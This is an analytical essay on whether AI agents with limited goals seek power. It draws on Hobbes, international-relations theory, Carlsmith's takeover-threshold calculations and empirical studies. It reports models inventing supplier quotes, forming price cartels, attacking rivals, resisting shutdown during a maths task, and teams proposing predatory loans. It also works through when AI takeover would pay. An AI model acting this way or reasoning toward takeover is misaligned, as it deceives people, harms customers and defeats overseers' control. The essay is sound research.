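Neither grid contains an agent that would step aside because another asked it to. Tarsney's example of friends ordering a pizza together shows how much this matters. The friends all happen to like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each could get any pizza on the menu for certain, so on Tarsney's definition each has absolute power over the order.

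One friend's absolute power doesn't reduce the others', because under this definition, as under Stavrianos's, power is what one agent could bring about given how the others are disposed to act. But the friends can't all use their power to order different pizzas at once.

The friends would have the same power even if one of them secretly preferred anchovies, as long as they all remained willing to give way. Tarsney thinks power plausibly becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and are unwilling to defer to each other. I can then be sure of my pizza only if you can't stop me, so when I seek power over the order, I am to some extent trying to take it from you. He leaves open exactly when this happens and says it would be valuable to investigate the question formally.

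Harris and Suo's human and AI meet both of his conditions, since their goals are unrelated and neither gives weight to what the other wants. A coffee robot and a cleaner who meet in a doorway also want different things, but one of them can wait a few seconds for the other to pass. A robot willing to wait that long can finish its errand without power over the cleaner, though it needs some assurance that the cleaner won't block it for much longer.

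## Agents with limited aims that cannot trust each other

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argued that people who can't trust each other will keep seeking power even if they want very little. In chapter 11 he attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". Some people want greater pleasures, he writes, but others could be content with moderate power and seek more because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping what they need to live well.

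Chapter 13 explains why they can't be sure. People are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. Anyone who plants a field or builds a comfortable house can therefore expect others to band together and take it, and perhaps the owner's life as well. The most reasonable precaution is to strike first and keep mastering other people until no one left could be a danger. Only some people enjoy conquest for its own sake. The rest would gladly live "within modest bounds", but Hobbes thinks they wouldn't survive long if they only defended themselves.

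Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition, glory and diffidence, by which he means distrust. Distrust is the one that can drive agents with limited aims to fight, even when the game isn't zero-sum. In the war he describes, nobody farms, builds or trades by sea, because nobody can count on keeping the results, so almost everyone loses. He contrasts people with bees and ants, which he says live together without needing a ruler and whose private good is the same as the common good. Game theorists would call this a common-payoff game.

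It is less clear how much power distrust justifies. Hobbes replies to readers who doubt him that they lock their doors at night, and their chests even inside the house, although they have laws and armed officers to protect them. This suggests that they distrust their neighbours and servants. But a lock is a small precaution that threatens nobody, and someone with a good enough lock does not need to gain power over the neighbours.

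### States that want to be safe

Hobbes observed that kings have no ruler above them, so they keep forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. Political scientists disagree about how much power such a state needs if it only wants to be safe. Much of the debate is about the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions endanger the others.

In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked when states can escape that dilemma. Part of his answer uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. States are more likely to cooperate when they have little to lose from being exploited and little to gain from exploiting others, when peace is very beneficial and conflict very harmful, and when each expects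 the other to cooperate.

The rest of his answer concerns weapons and geography. It matters whether defence is easier than attack, and whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Combining these two conditions gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive and offensive preparations look alike | Most dangerous: a state that arms for safety threatens its neighbours | States still alarm each other, but each can be fairly safe without endangering the rest |
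| They look different | States can arm without alarming others, and an aggressor's preparations give some warning | Safest |

Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) and later work, argued that states want enough power to be safe, and that more than that can make a state less safe because other states become afraid and ally against it. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), also assumes that states want to survive, but argues that a state is safest when it is much stronger than all others, because it can never be certain what they intend or how much power it will need decades from now. On his account, states therefore take opportunities to gain power whenever the likely benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

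The disagreement between Waltz and Mearsheimer resembles the dispute over the coffee robot, since both concern whether extra precautions help secure a limited aim. Survival is a limited aim, but a state can always make it slightly more certain. Mearsheimer's state keeps adding power for that reason, as Bostrom's agent keeps checking that it has 32 paperclips. Waltz thinks that beyond some point extra power makes survival less likely, because other states combine against a strong one. Mearsheimer agrees that this sometimes happens, but he thinks states do it slowly and often leave the work to others.

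The two theories are also relevant to whether power-seeking requires a zero-sum game. If power means a share of the total, it is zero-sum, since one state can't increase its share without reducing another's. Safety isn't zero-sum, because two states behind good walls can both be safe. But when attack is easy, a state can be safe only by being stronger than its neighbours, and they can't all be stronger than each other. Even states that want nothing from each other then compete for power as if the game were zero-sum.

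A state that wrongly thinks its neighbours could overrun it has the same reason to arm as one that is right. Van Evera argues that war is more likely when conquest is easy, partly because states then expand to defend themselves. But he considers it more urgent to control *illusions* that attack is easy, and admits that nobody knows quite where these illusions come from.

Making attack easier may not always leave states worse off. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that states are worst off when attack has a moderate advantage. They then need heavy armaments to deter each other, and any wars are large and long. When attack has a great advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and less destructive. If so, how much power frightened states gather is a poor guide to how likely they are to fight.

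### When taking over would pay

An AI might have to choose between cooperating with people and trying to take control from them, a starker choice than most states face. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) sets out what would make the attempt rational. The AI must make plans and act on them, and it must care about some outcome far enough in the future that it has time to take over and then use its new power. An AI that only cares about fetching a coffee in the next five minutes has no reason to try, because it can't take over the world in that time.

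Even an AI that meets these conditions must prefer its best takeover plan to its best peaceful plan. Carlsmith says this depends on five factors:

- how much the AI values its best peaceful plan
- how much it values the position it would be in after taking over
- how much it minds what it would have to do on the way, which he calls inhibition
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
- how much it minds trying and failing

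In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith applies much the same framework to an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. We can infer very little about whether she will try it from the fact that $10 million would be useful to her, because her decision also depends on how much she likes her present life, what the money would be worth to her as a fugitive, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught.

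A simple calculation, which is only an illustration, combines the five factors. Let C be the value to the AI of cooperating, F the value of trying to take over and failing, and T the value of succeeding, after subtracting whatever the AI minds doing on the way. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth pT + (1 − p)F on average. Provided that T is greater than F, this exceeds C when

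p > (C − F)/(T − F).

The table gives this threshold for two AIs. One gets 0.95 by cooperating, perhaps because it has a bounded goal that people are happy to let it achieve. The other gets 0.05, perhaps because it has an open-ended goal and people allow it only a small share of the world's resources.

| Circumstances | Chance of success needed if cooperating gives 0.95 | Chance needed if cooperating gives 0.05 |
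|---|---|---|
| Failure is worth 0 and success 1 | 95% | 5% |
| As in the first row, but the AI minds the necessary acts by 0.1, whether or not it succeeds | No chance is high enough | 15% |
| As in the first row, but failure is worth −1 | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| As in the first row, but cooperating carries a 50% risk of being disabled and getting nothing | 47.5% | 2.5% |

The AI with the bounded goal has so little to gain that even a mild dislike of lying or hurting people stops it. The AI that gets 0.05 has much more to gain, so mild inhibitions hardly restrain it, but a severe penalty for failure makes a large difference.

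A bounded goal has this effect only if a failed attempt puts the goal at risk. Suppose a coffee robot that fails to take over gets a reprimand and usually still delivers the coffee, so F is 0.9. The threshold then falls from 95% to 50%. A bounded task can also be hard, like inventing whole-brain emulation, and cooperating might then be worth far less than 0.95. One reader of the 2024 essay was more pessimistic about AIs in general, and expected them to place almost no value on the best peaceful option because their values would barely overlap with people's.

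Carlsmith uses Bostrom's paperclip example to show how much the usual argument for power-seeking depends on takeover being easy. An AI that wants a single paperclip might take over the world to check that the paperclip exists, but only if the attempt is nearly risk-free. If it had even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed, he thinks the plan would be much less appealing.

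In Carlsmith's reconstruction, the classic argument for catastrophe assumes an AI so capable that it could take over very easily in many ways. Such an AI could ignore the consequences of failure, and it could get around most of its inhibitions by choosing a plan that avoids whatever it minds doing. Even the AI with 0.95 would take over if it had a plan that worked 99.9% of the time. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI will be in this position if capabilities rise very fast, but he doesn't think it is certain, since many slightly weaker AIs would exist by then.

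If an AI needs allies with different goals, it has to share the result with them, which lowers T. This matters most for open-ended goals. An AI that wants as much computing power as possible loses two thirds of it if it has to split it evenly with two partners, but three robots that each want one cup of coffee can share resources and all get their coffee.

Carlsmith has thus moved somewhat closer to Crawford and Thorstad's view. He writes that he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work, and credits both of them, among others, with pressing this criticism. He still expects people to come to depend on AIs not wanting to take over, or on people's success in restricting what AIs can do.

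### What fear restores

The last row of the table applies Hobbes's argument to an AI. The AI wants no more than before, but a 50% risk of being disabled halves the value of cooperating, so the threshold falls from 95% to 47.5%. The AI then seeks far more power than its task would require if it could trust the people around it, but possibly no more than the task requires when those people might switch it off.

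The threshold treats the other side's behaviour as fixed, but people may be considering disabling the AI partly because they fear it. Suppose two agents each get 0.95 if neither attacks, and a first strike succeeds 60% of the time. A successful striker gets 1 and its victim gets nothing. If the strike fails, the striker gets nothing and the other agent still gets 0.95. If both decide to strike, each has an even chance of moving first.

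If an agent expects peace, waiting is better than striking (0.95 versus 0.6). If it expects the other to strike, striking is better than waiting (0.49 versus 0.38 on average). Peace and war are therefore both Nash equilibria, and the agent should strike only if it thinks the other is more than 76% likely to do so. The next table shows the same calculation for other values of peace and other chances of success.

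| Value of peace to each agent | First strike works 30% of the time | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Never strike | Strike if the other is more than 76% likely to | Strike if the other is more than 11% likely to |
| 0.5 | Never strike | Always strike | Always strike |
| 0.05 | Always strike | Always strike | Always strike |

Agents that gain almost nothing from peace fight whether or not they trust each other. Agents that get 0.5 from peace are in a prisoner's dilemma once a first strike is likely to work. If a first strike has a 60% chance of working, both attack and get 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 each would have gotten from peace.

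Trust matters most for agents that are content with peace, and they need more of it when attacking is easier. Contented agents can leave each other alone when first strikes usually fail, even if each expects the worst, but when first strikes almost always work, a suspicion of 12% is enough to start a war that neither side wants. Jervis's two conditions both apply here. Easy attack lowers the level of suspicion needed to start a war, and readable intentions help keep suspicion low.

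People have better ways to judge an AI's intentions than an AI has to judge theirs. Developers can put an AI through thousands of staged situations before they rely on it. An AI has to judge people largely by their record and their promises, and companies routinely replace old models with new ones. Researchers have tested how current language models behave in that position by threatening them with replacement.

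Relative strength also affects how much fear matters in an AI's decision to take over. A very weak AI has plenty to fear, but its chance of success is too small for fear to change its decision. An AI that nobody could disable has nothing to fear, so only temptation could lead it to take over. Fear changes the decision mostly between these extremes, where each side can seriously hurt the other, which is the rough equality that Hobbes assumes.

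### Trade instead of war

In a comment under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Matthew Barnett, later a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued that an AI with alien values could do better by trading than by fighting. It could seek the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. Violence would be far riskier, because everyone whose goals a takeover would harm, including other AIs, would have reason to fight back. Somebody might discover the plot early or catch the AI recruiting allies, or the AI might lose the war.

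Barnett also doubts that AIs would unite against humanity. He expects any war of conquest to set one coalition of people and AIs against another. He rejects the objection that powerful agents who don't share your values will always have reason to take over the world from you, because it would apply equally to people. His own values differ at least somewhat from those of almost everyone else on Earth, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him.

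His reply convincingly rebuts the idea that different values automatically lead to war. It is weaker evidence about what AIs would do, because most of the people who leave Barnett alone live under enforced laws. Many of them would also hate to hurt him, and hardly any could take over the world if they tried. Owen Cotton-Barratt answered that the argument fits within Carlsmith's framework, because lawful trade is a better peaceful option. In terms of the formula, trade raises C and resistance lowers the chance of success, by amounts that depend on the AI and the laws.

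*The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* attributes a similar view to a large share of social scientists, perhaps most. War is usually costlier, riskier and more wasteful than trade between rational parties, provided they have adequate information and can negotiate successfully. Suppose two sides dispute resources worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Each expects 40 from war, so both prefer any division that gives each side between 40 and 60.

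Now suppose that each side wrongly believes it has a 75% chance of winning. Each then expects 65 from war and won't accept less, but two shares of 65 add up to more than 100. Better information would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help if both sides already knew that one of them would have a 90% chance of winning next year. The weaker side would then expect nothing from a war, since its 10% chance is worth 10 and fighting costs 10. The stronger side could therefore take back almost everything it had agreed to share. Unless the stronger side can bind itself to keep today's bargain, the weaker side does better by fighting now, when it can expect 40.

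People could be the side losing power if AIs keep improving. But an individual AI might also be losing power if its developers will soon have a stronger model that can help them control it. Either side could want peace on today's terms and still attack, because it can't be sure those terms will last.

### Legal rights as a way to make peace last

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein propose a legal solution to this problem. They consider AIs that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, pursue long-term plans and have somewhat different goals from people's. Under present law, such an AI would be its developer's property. A company would rather have an AI that shares 80% of its goals than one that shares 40%, so it has reason to switch off or reprogram the second. That AI has reason to resist, and its resistance gives the company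 and perhaps the government reason to try harder.

Their model treats this as a prisoner's dilemma. The only Nash equilibrium is for each side to try to destroy or permanently disempower the other, though both would be better off at peace. In the illustration above, a contented AI and contented people can have a second, peaceful equilibrium. The model's result therefore depends on peace being worth too little to at least one side, or on each side having a strong enough reason to strike first.

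Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of punishment wouldn't help under present law. An AI that expects its owners to switch it off has little more to lose if it rebels and fails. In the formula, C and F are then equal, so the threshold is zero and any chance of success is worth taking. Punishment could deter such an AI only if it were worse than being switched off.

A treaty between people and AIs wouldn't help either, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, nobody would be left to enforce it. As Hobbes wrote, "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Salib and Goldstein are also sceptical about giving AIs a right not to be switched off arbitrarily, because people couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it as AIs became more capable, and because the right is roughly zero-sum, with people losing whatever the AI gains from it.

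Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI might then sell people a cancer cure in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides better off. As the gains built up, each side would lose more by destroying the other. Salib and Goldstein expect this to make peace by far the most profitable choice, though they don't claim it would prevent all conflict. In a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, they point out that corporations and nation-states already have such rights, and argue that the rights reduce conflict among them too.

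The proposal would also give AIs something to lose through punishment. If an AI owns property and can pursue its own goals, a fine or a ban on trading can make failing to cooperate worse for it than cooperating. Salib and Goldstein therefore see these rights as a precondition for imposing legal duties on AIs.

The objection about credible promises also applies to Salib and Goldstein's own proposal, since people could abolish an AI's property rights as easily as its right to stay on. Salib and Goldstein can answer that people would lose money by abolishing property rights, but then the profits protect these rights only as long as they last. Higher profits may not remove the need for trust. In the earlier table, raising the value of peace from 0.5 to 0.95 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game where peace is possible. But if first strikes work 90% of the time, even very profitable trade fails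 once each side thinks the other is 12% likely to attack.

Long-run profits from trade also give an agent a reason to keep the peace only if it cares about the long run. Suppose that a successful takeover is worth a fixed 1 and trade is worth 0.05 a year. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, endless trade is worth 0.5, so a takeover is worthwhile only if it is more likely than not to succeed. With a factor of 0.95, trade is worth 1 and no takeover is worthwhile. But if the winner could keep using what it had taken, a more patient agent would also value victory more, so it might not be any more inclined to keep the peace.

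### Whose cooperation is worth keeping

Trade protects people only while their cooperation is worth more to an AI than the resources it could get by removing them. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to remain worthwhile for much longer than many people think. People may stay better than AIs at some valuable activities. Even if they don't, an AI's time may become so valuable that it gains by leaving less valuable tasks to people. Economists call this comparative advantage.

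Suppose a person needs an hour to do some filing that an AI could do in one minute. If the AI could spend that minute on research worth $20 instead, it gains $10 by paying the person $10 to do the filing. But the person also uses land, food and electricity. If the AI could earn $50 an hour from those resources, it would gain more by taking them than by trading, unless taking them cost at least $40. Comparative advantage explains why the AI can gain from trading with the person, but it doesn't guarantee that the gain exceeds the value of what the person consumes.

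Erich Grunewald raised a version of this problem in reply to Barnett's comment. Fighting Neanderthals brought losses and risks for modern humans, who were not a united group and could have traded instead. The Neanderthals still died out, which Grunewald attributes largely to modern humans, and he thinks AIs might likewise compete with people for land and energy. Barnett accepted that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out this way, but denied that it happens by default whenever the two populations have different values.

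Cotton-Barratt worried about a takeover without violence. AIs might acquire most of the power lawfully, decide that people use too many physical resources, and reduce people's rights and numbers by legitimate means until only a few were left in something like a nature reserve. Property law wouldn't protect people, because the AIs would control the law. Carlsmith's threshold wouldn't reveal the danger if gaining power lawfully counted as cooperating.

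An AI with a bounded goal, by contrast, has little use for other people's land and electricity. A robot that wants one cup of coffee gains almost nothing from taking them or from years of profitable trade. In the first table, trade could at best raise the value of cooperating from 0.95 to 1, while removing the 50% risk of being disabled would raise it from 0.475 to 0.95. For such an AI, the right not to be switched off, which Salib and Goldstein consider too weak, could matter more than the right to make contracts.

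A promise of such a right is also more credible when the task is short. The coffee robot needs to know only that nobody will disable it in the next ten minutes, and its owner, who wants the coffee, has no reason to disable it. An AI that must look after a pension fund for forty years needs a much longer assurance. If the risk of being disabled is 1% a year, it has only a 67% chance of finishing the job. Its goal may be as limited as the robot's, but its longer task gives it far more reason to seek power for protection.

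## Games in which scarcity or cooperation is varied

Hobbes treated competition and distrust as separate causes of quarrel. Competition is easier to study, because an experimenter can keep the agents the same and change only the supply of resources or whether the agents have rivals. If agents seek only as much power as they need, they should interfere with each other less as supplies grow, but if instrumental convergence is strong, they should keep gathering power even when nothing is scarce.

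### Apples and a beam

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment of this kind, which used a game called Gathering, designed at DeepMind. Two agents walk around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Each can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. The researchers varied how long an apple took to grow back and how long a player stayed out. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting and counted how often the agents fired.

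Agents fired at each other often if they had trained where apples grew back slowly or where a hit removed a rival for a long time. They fired less where apples were plentiful, and when apples were very abundant, even patient agents didn't learn to attack. Apples then grew faster than the agents could pick them, so a rival didn't reduce the number an agent got.

A rough calculation shows when the incentive to attack ends. Suppose each agent can pick at most one apple per step, and two peaceful agents share the crop equally. The attacker picks nothing during the five steps an attack takes. The rival then stays away for 25 steps, the figure in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a later study that uses the same game.

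| Apples that grow per step | Agent's apples after 30 peaceful steps | Agent's apples if it attacks first | Gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 22.5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 1.8 | 27 | 25 | −2 |
| 2 or more | 30 | 25 | −5 |

Attacking benefits an agent until about 1.67 apples grow per step, which is close to the 2 that the agents can pick together. The threshold is this high because these agents always gain from another apple. An agent that needed only three apples in 30 steps would have no reason to attack in any row of the table, since it would get three even in the poorest orchard. Gathering therefore shows how scarcity affects agents with an open-ended goal, and agents with a limited goal might stop attacking at a much lower growth rate.

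Patience made the agents more aggressive, since the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Larger neural networks did too, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to aiming at another player being harder to learn than walking to an apple. They also tested a game called Wolfpack, in which two wolves hunt the same prey and earn more if both are near when one catches it. Hunting together was the harder skill there, and the more capable wolves, those with larger networks, cooperated more.

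Scarcity also gave the agents a defensive reason to attack. When the researchers matched aggressive agents with peaceful ones, most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. An agent did better by attacking even when its rival was aggressive, because two attackers take turns removing each other, so each gets at least some time alone with the apples.

### A lake with five fishers

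In Gathering, greed benefits the agent that removes its rival, but in GovSim, a simulation of shared resources, it can leave every agent worse off. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

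Five agents can each take 10 tons from the lake every month, which gives each of them 120 tons after a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons. The researchers tested fifteen models in this setting and two equivalent ones, a pasture and a polluted river, with five runs of each. The instructions avoided wording that might encourage either greed or cooperation. GPT-4o did best, but it sustained the resource for the full twelve months in only 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus, from Anthropic, did so in 46.7%, and many smaller models never got past the first month. All of these models are now more than two years old.

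Piatti and colleagues attribute collapses mostly to poor foresight rather than to agents wanting too much. Models that were better at working out a sustainable catch in separate tests also kept the resource alive for longer. When asked to choose a catch without group discussion, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. An agent that wanted as many fish as possible over the year would have good reason to limit its catch, so these agents were failing even by a selfish standard.

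The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory saying how much everyone could take before next month's supply would shrink. On average, this made the resource last four months longer. They describe the sentence as a prompt for universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But it also gives the agents a number that many of them couldn't work out, so the improvement may come more from having that number than from moral reasoning.

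Removing the monthly discussion also increased overuse, by 22% for the four most successful models. With discussion, the agents usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. In another test, four copies of GPT-4o had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer joined that was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the catches became much less equal. The selfish goal didn't always prevent restraint, though. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large share at first and then cut back after discussions with the others.

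### Two agents and no food

Agents in GovSim can lose their income but cannot die. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) made death possible in a simulation modelled on Sugarscape, a classic computer model of agents foraging on a grid. Their agents use energy whether they move or stay put, gain it from food on the grid, and die when they have none left. They can also share energy, or kill another agent and take its energy. The researchers gave eight language models these rules without telling them to survive or pursue any other goal.

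In the test of extreme scarcity, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In a second version, the researchers added one sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack, standard prompt | Trials with an attack, "simulation game" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
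| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

The results don't support the paper's claim that larger models are more aggressive, because the five models that never attacked include GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away energy in 83.3% of its trials under the standard prompt.

Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per cell. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time.

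Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its attacks reflect a genuine survival instinct and not strategic game-playing, but another explanation fits at least as well. The human writing used to train the model includes many stories about two starving people, and the rules mention killing as a way to get energy. Calling the situation a game may prompt a different kind of story. The researchers saw similar behaviour with softer wordings, such as "attack and eliminate" instead of "attack and kill", so the verb was probably not the cause.

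Need could also explain the attacks. Standing still uses one unit per step, so taking a neighbour's 20 units would keep an agent alive for up to 20 more steps, during which it might find food. Seeing how the agents behave when food is plentiful would help separate need from imitation, but the study has no clean comparison. In a longer simulation, up to 60 agents lived on food that grew back. GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked at times. But those agents could also reproduce and had many neighbours, so scarcity wasn't the only difference.

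The study's best evidence on whether agents take more than they need to survive comes from agents acting alone. In 200 steps, a lone GPT-4.1 agent built up nearly 3,000 units of energy, although moving at every step would have used only 400. It had no rivals to compete with, but nobody had told it when the run would end, and it could do little under the rules except collect energy. In the longer simulation, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while GPT-4o agents in the same environment kept exploring.

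In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure, either along a safe path or through a poison zone that they were warned would soon kill them. GPT-4o set out every time when the path was safe and a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 went every time in both cases. An agent could refuse without valuing its life above the treasure. By Russell's argument about coffee, an agent that wants only the treasure has no reason to set out if it expects to die on the way.

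Storytelling complicates the results even more in MACHIAVELLI (2023), an older benchmark made of text-based games. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, a Berkeley dissertation that presents the benchmark, reports that agents maximising reward in these games systematically tended to deceive and seek power, though simple interventions improved their conduct. A single agent plays each game by choosing how the story continues, so its rivals and victims are scripted characters. Writers of adventure stories often let the hero get ahead by outwitting an enemy or gaining a throne. An agent trained on the reward will learn to do the same, but we can infer little from this about how often power would be useful in a setting that wasn't written to be exciting.

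### One vending machine, then several

Running a shop is closer to a job that a company might give an AI. *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests whether a language model can run a simulated vending machine over a long period. It notes that the job involves acquiring capital, an ability that could also be used for harm. A second version, by Andon Labs, lasts a simulated year and adds complications such as adversarial suppliers. Its score is an average over five runs (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). In a third version, the Arena, several agents each run a machine at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

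The second version and the Arena come close to the comparison needed here, because an agent does much the same job without rivals in the former and with them in the Arena. Without rivals, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000, according to Futurism. Inc. reports that along the way it told a supplier about lower quotes from other distributors, which it had made up. An agent can therefore deceive people even when it has no competitors, although haggling over a price is itself a conflict of interest.

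In the Arena, the agents also tried to control each other. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel and that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor a wholesale customer dependent on it for supplies. A TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes describes a round in which the agents were all buying drinks for $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, persuaded its two rivals to sell for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. If every customer buys the cheapest drink, that cut nearly triples its profit, because it earns 64 cents on every sale in the building instead of 65 cents on a third of them.

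According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke eleven of these truces across all runs, GPT broke two, and Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, broke one. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

Rivals gave the agents a strong reason to want influence over prices. Opus 5 averaged about $11,180 when running alone, but it finished the July 2026 Arena round with about $7,000, according to TechFeed. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. An agent running alone already controls the only machine and has nobody to fix prices with, so the absence of cartels in solo runs is no evidence of restraint.

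The rules explain much of this behaviour. The score is the final bank balance, so more money always raises it, and customers' losses don't count. Opus 5 paid out only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. These results also can't show that an agent gathered more money than its task required, because the task was to gather as much as possible. If Andon Labs set a fixed target instead, such as $2,000, we could see whether an agent stopped fixing prices after reaching it.

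But the rules can't be the whole explanation, because different models behaved differently under them. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than earlier Claude models, and the company found none of their deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. Opus 4.8 also made less money. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The company suggests this may be because Fable 5 dealt with the other agents much more overall. Instructions to maximise profit seem to encourage this kind of power-seeking, while a model's training affects whether it occurs.

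### Teams that share a goal

Members of a price cartel cooperate with each other, but their customers pay higher prices. Removing competition between agents may therefore not help people outside the group. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic by giving the same jobs to a single agent and to a team with one common goal. They excluded teams whose members compete for resources.

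Ten of the twelve jobs were consulting requests based on cases in which American regulators had taken action against companies. In the other two, the agents wrote software, one program to recommend news and the other to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. The researchers ran each consulting job 15 times and each software job 50 times. They chose jobs in which the most profitable solution would harm somebody, and scored each solution separately for effectiveness and ethics.

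In one job, a bank wants to make more money from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that a single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable borrowers, recognising this as predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. A team of copies proposed finding customers in poor areas and offering them loans that would refinance automatically. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

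Single agents refused more often, but refusals explain only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consulting jobs. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent wrote them also judged the teams' proposals less ethical. Role-playing probably isn't the main cause either, since the researchers asked the single agent to simulate a discussion among the same consultants.

In the transcripts, teams seem to have lost sight of the ethical problem when they divided the work. An agent that only had to search the web or project revenue usually did so without considering what the proposal was for. Some agents objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The objectors lost their influence over the result, although everyone on the team had been assigned the same goal. Li and Dennis's warning that power can become concentrated in a cooperative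 group seems to apply here, even though no agent needed to want power for itself.

The newer Claude Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings.

| Setting | Team's loss in ethics, Opus 4.1 | Team's loss in ethics, Opus 4.5 | Team's gain in business, Opus 4.1 | Team's gain in business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
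| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Where the ethics gap closed, the teams also lost most of their business advantage, which suggests that they had gained much of it at the expense of outsiders. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and teams of GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format.

The study measures harm to outsiders, not how much power the teams sought, so it can't show that they took more power than their jobs needed. A bank could raise its profits without trapping poor customers in debt, though probably not by as much. The teams were asked to raise profits with no upper limit, so, like the agents with vending machines, they had no point at which to stop.

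## Language models facing shutdown or replacement during routine work

Unlike a team told to raise profits, an agent given a list of maths problems can finish its task. If it receives a message halfway through the list that the computer is about to switch off, it can finish only by keeping its own program running a little longer. This would give the agent a small amount of power, no more than the task needs and far less than the takeover that Carlsmith's threshold concerns. But it may be more than the user allows, and several research groups have tested whether language models take it anyway.

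### A maths task cut short

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message saying that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer further problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that the three most capable models (o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, and Grok 4 from xAI) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

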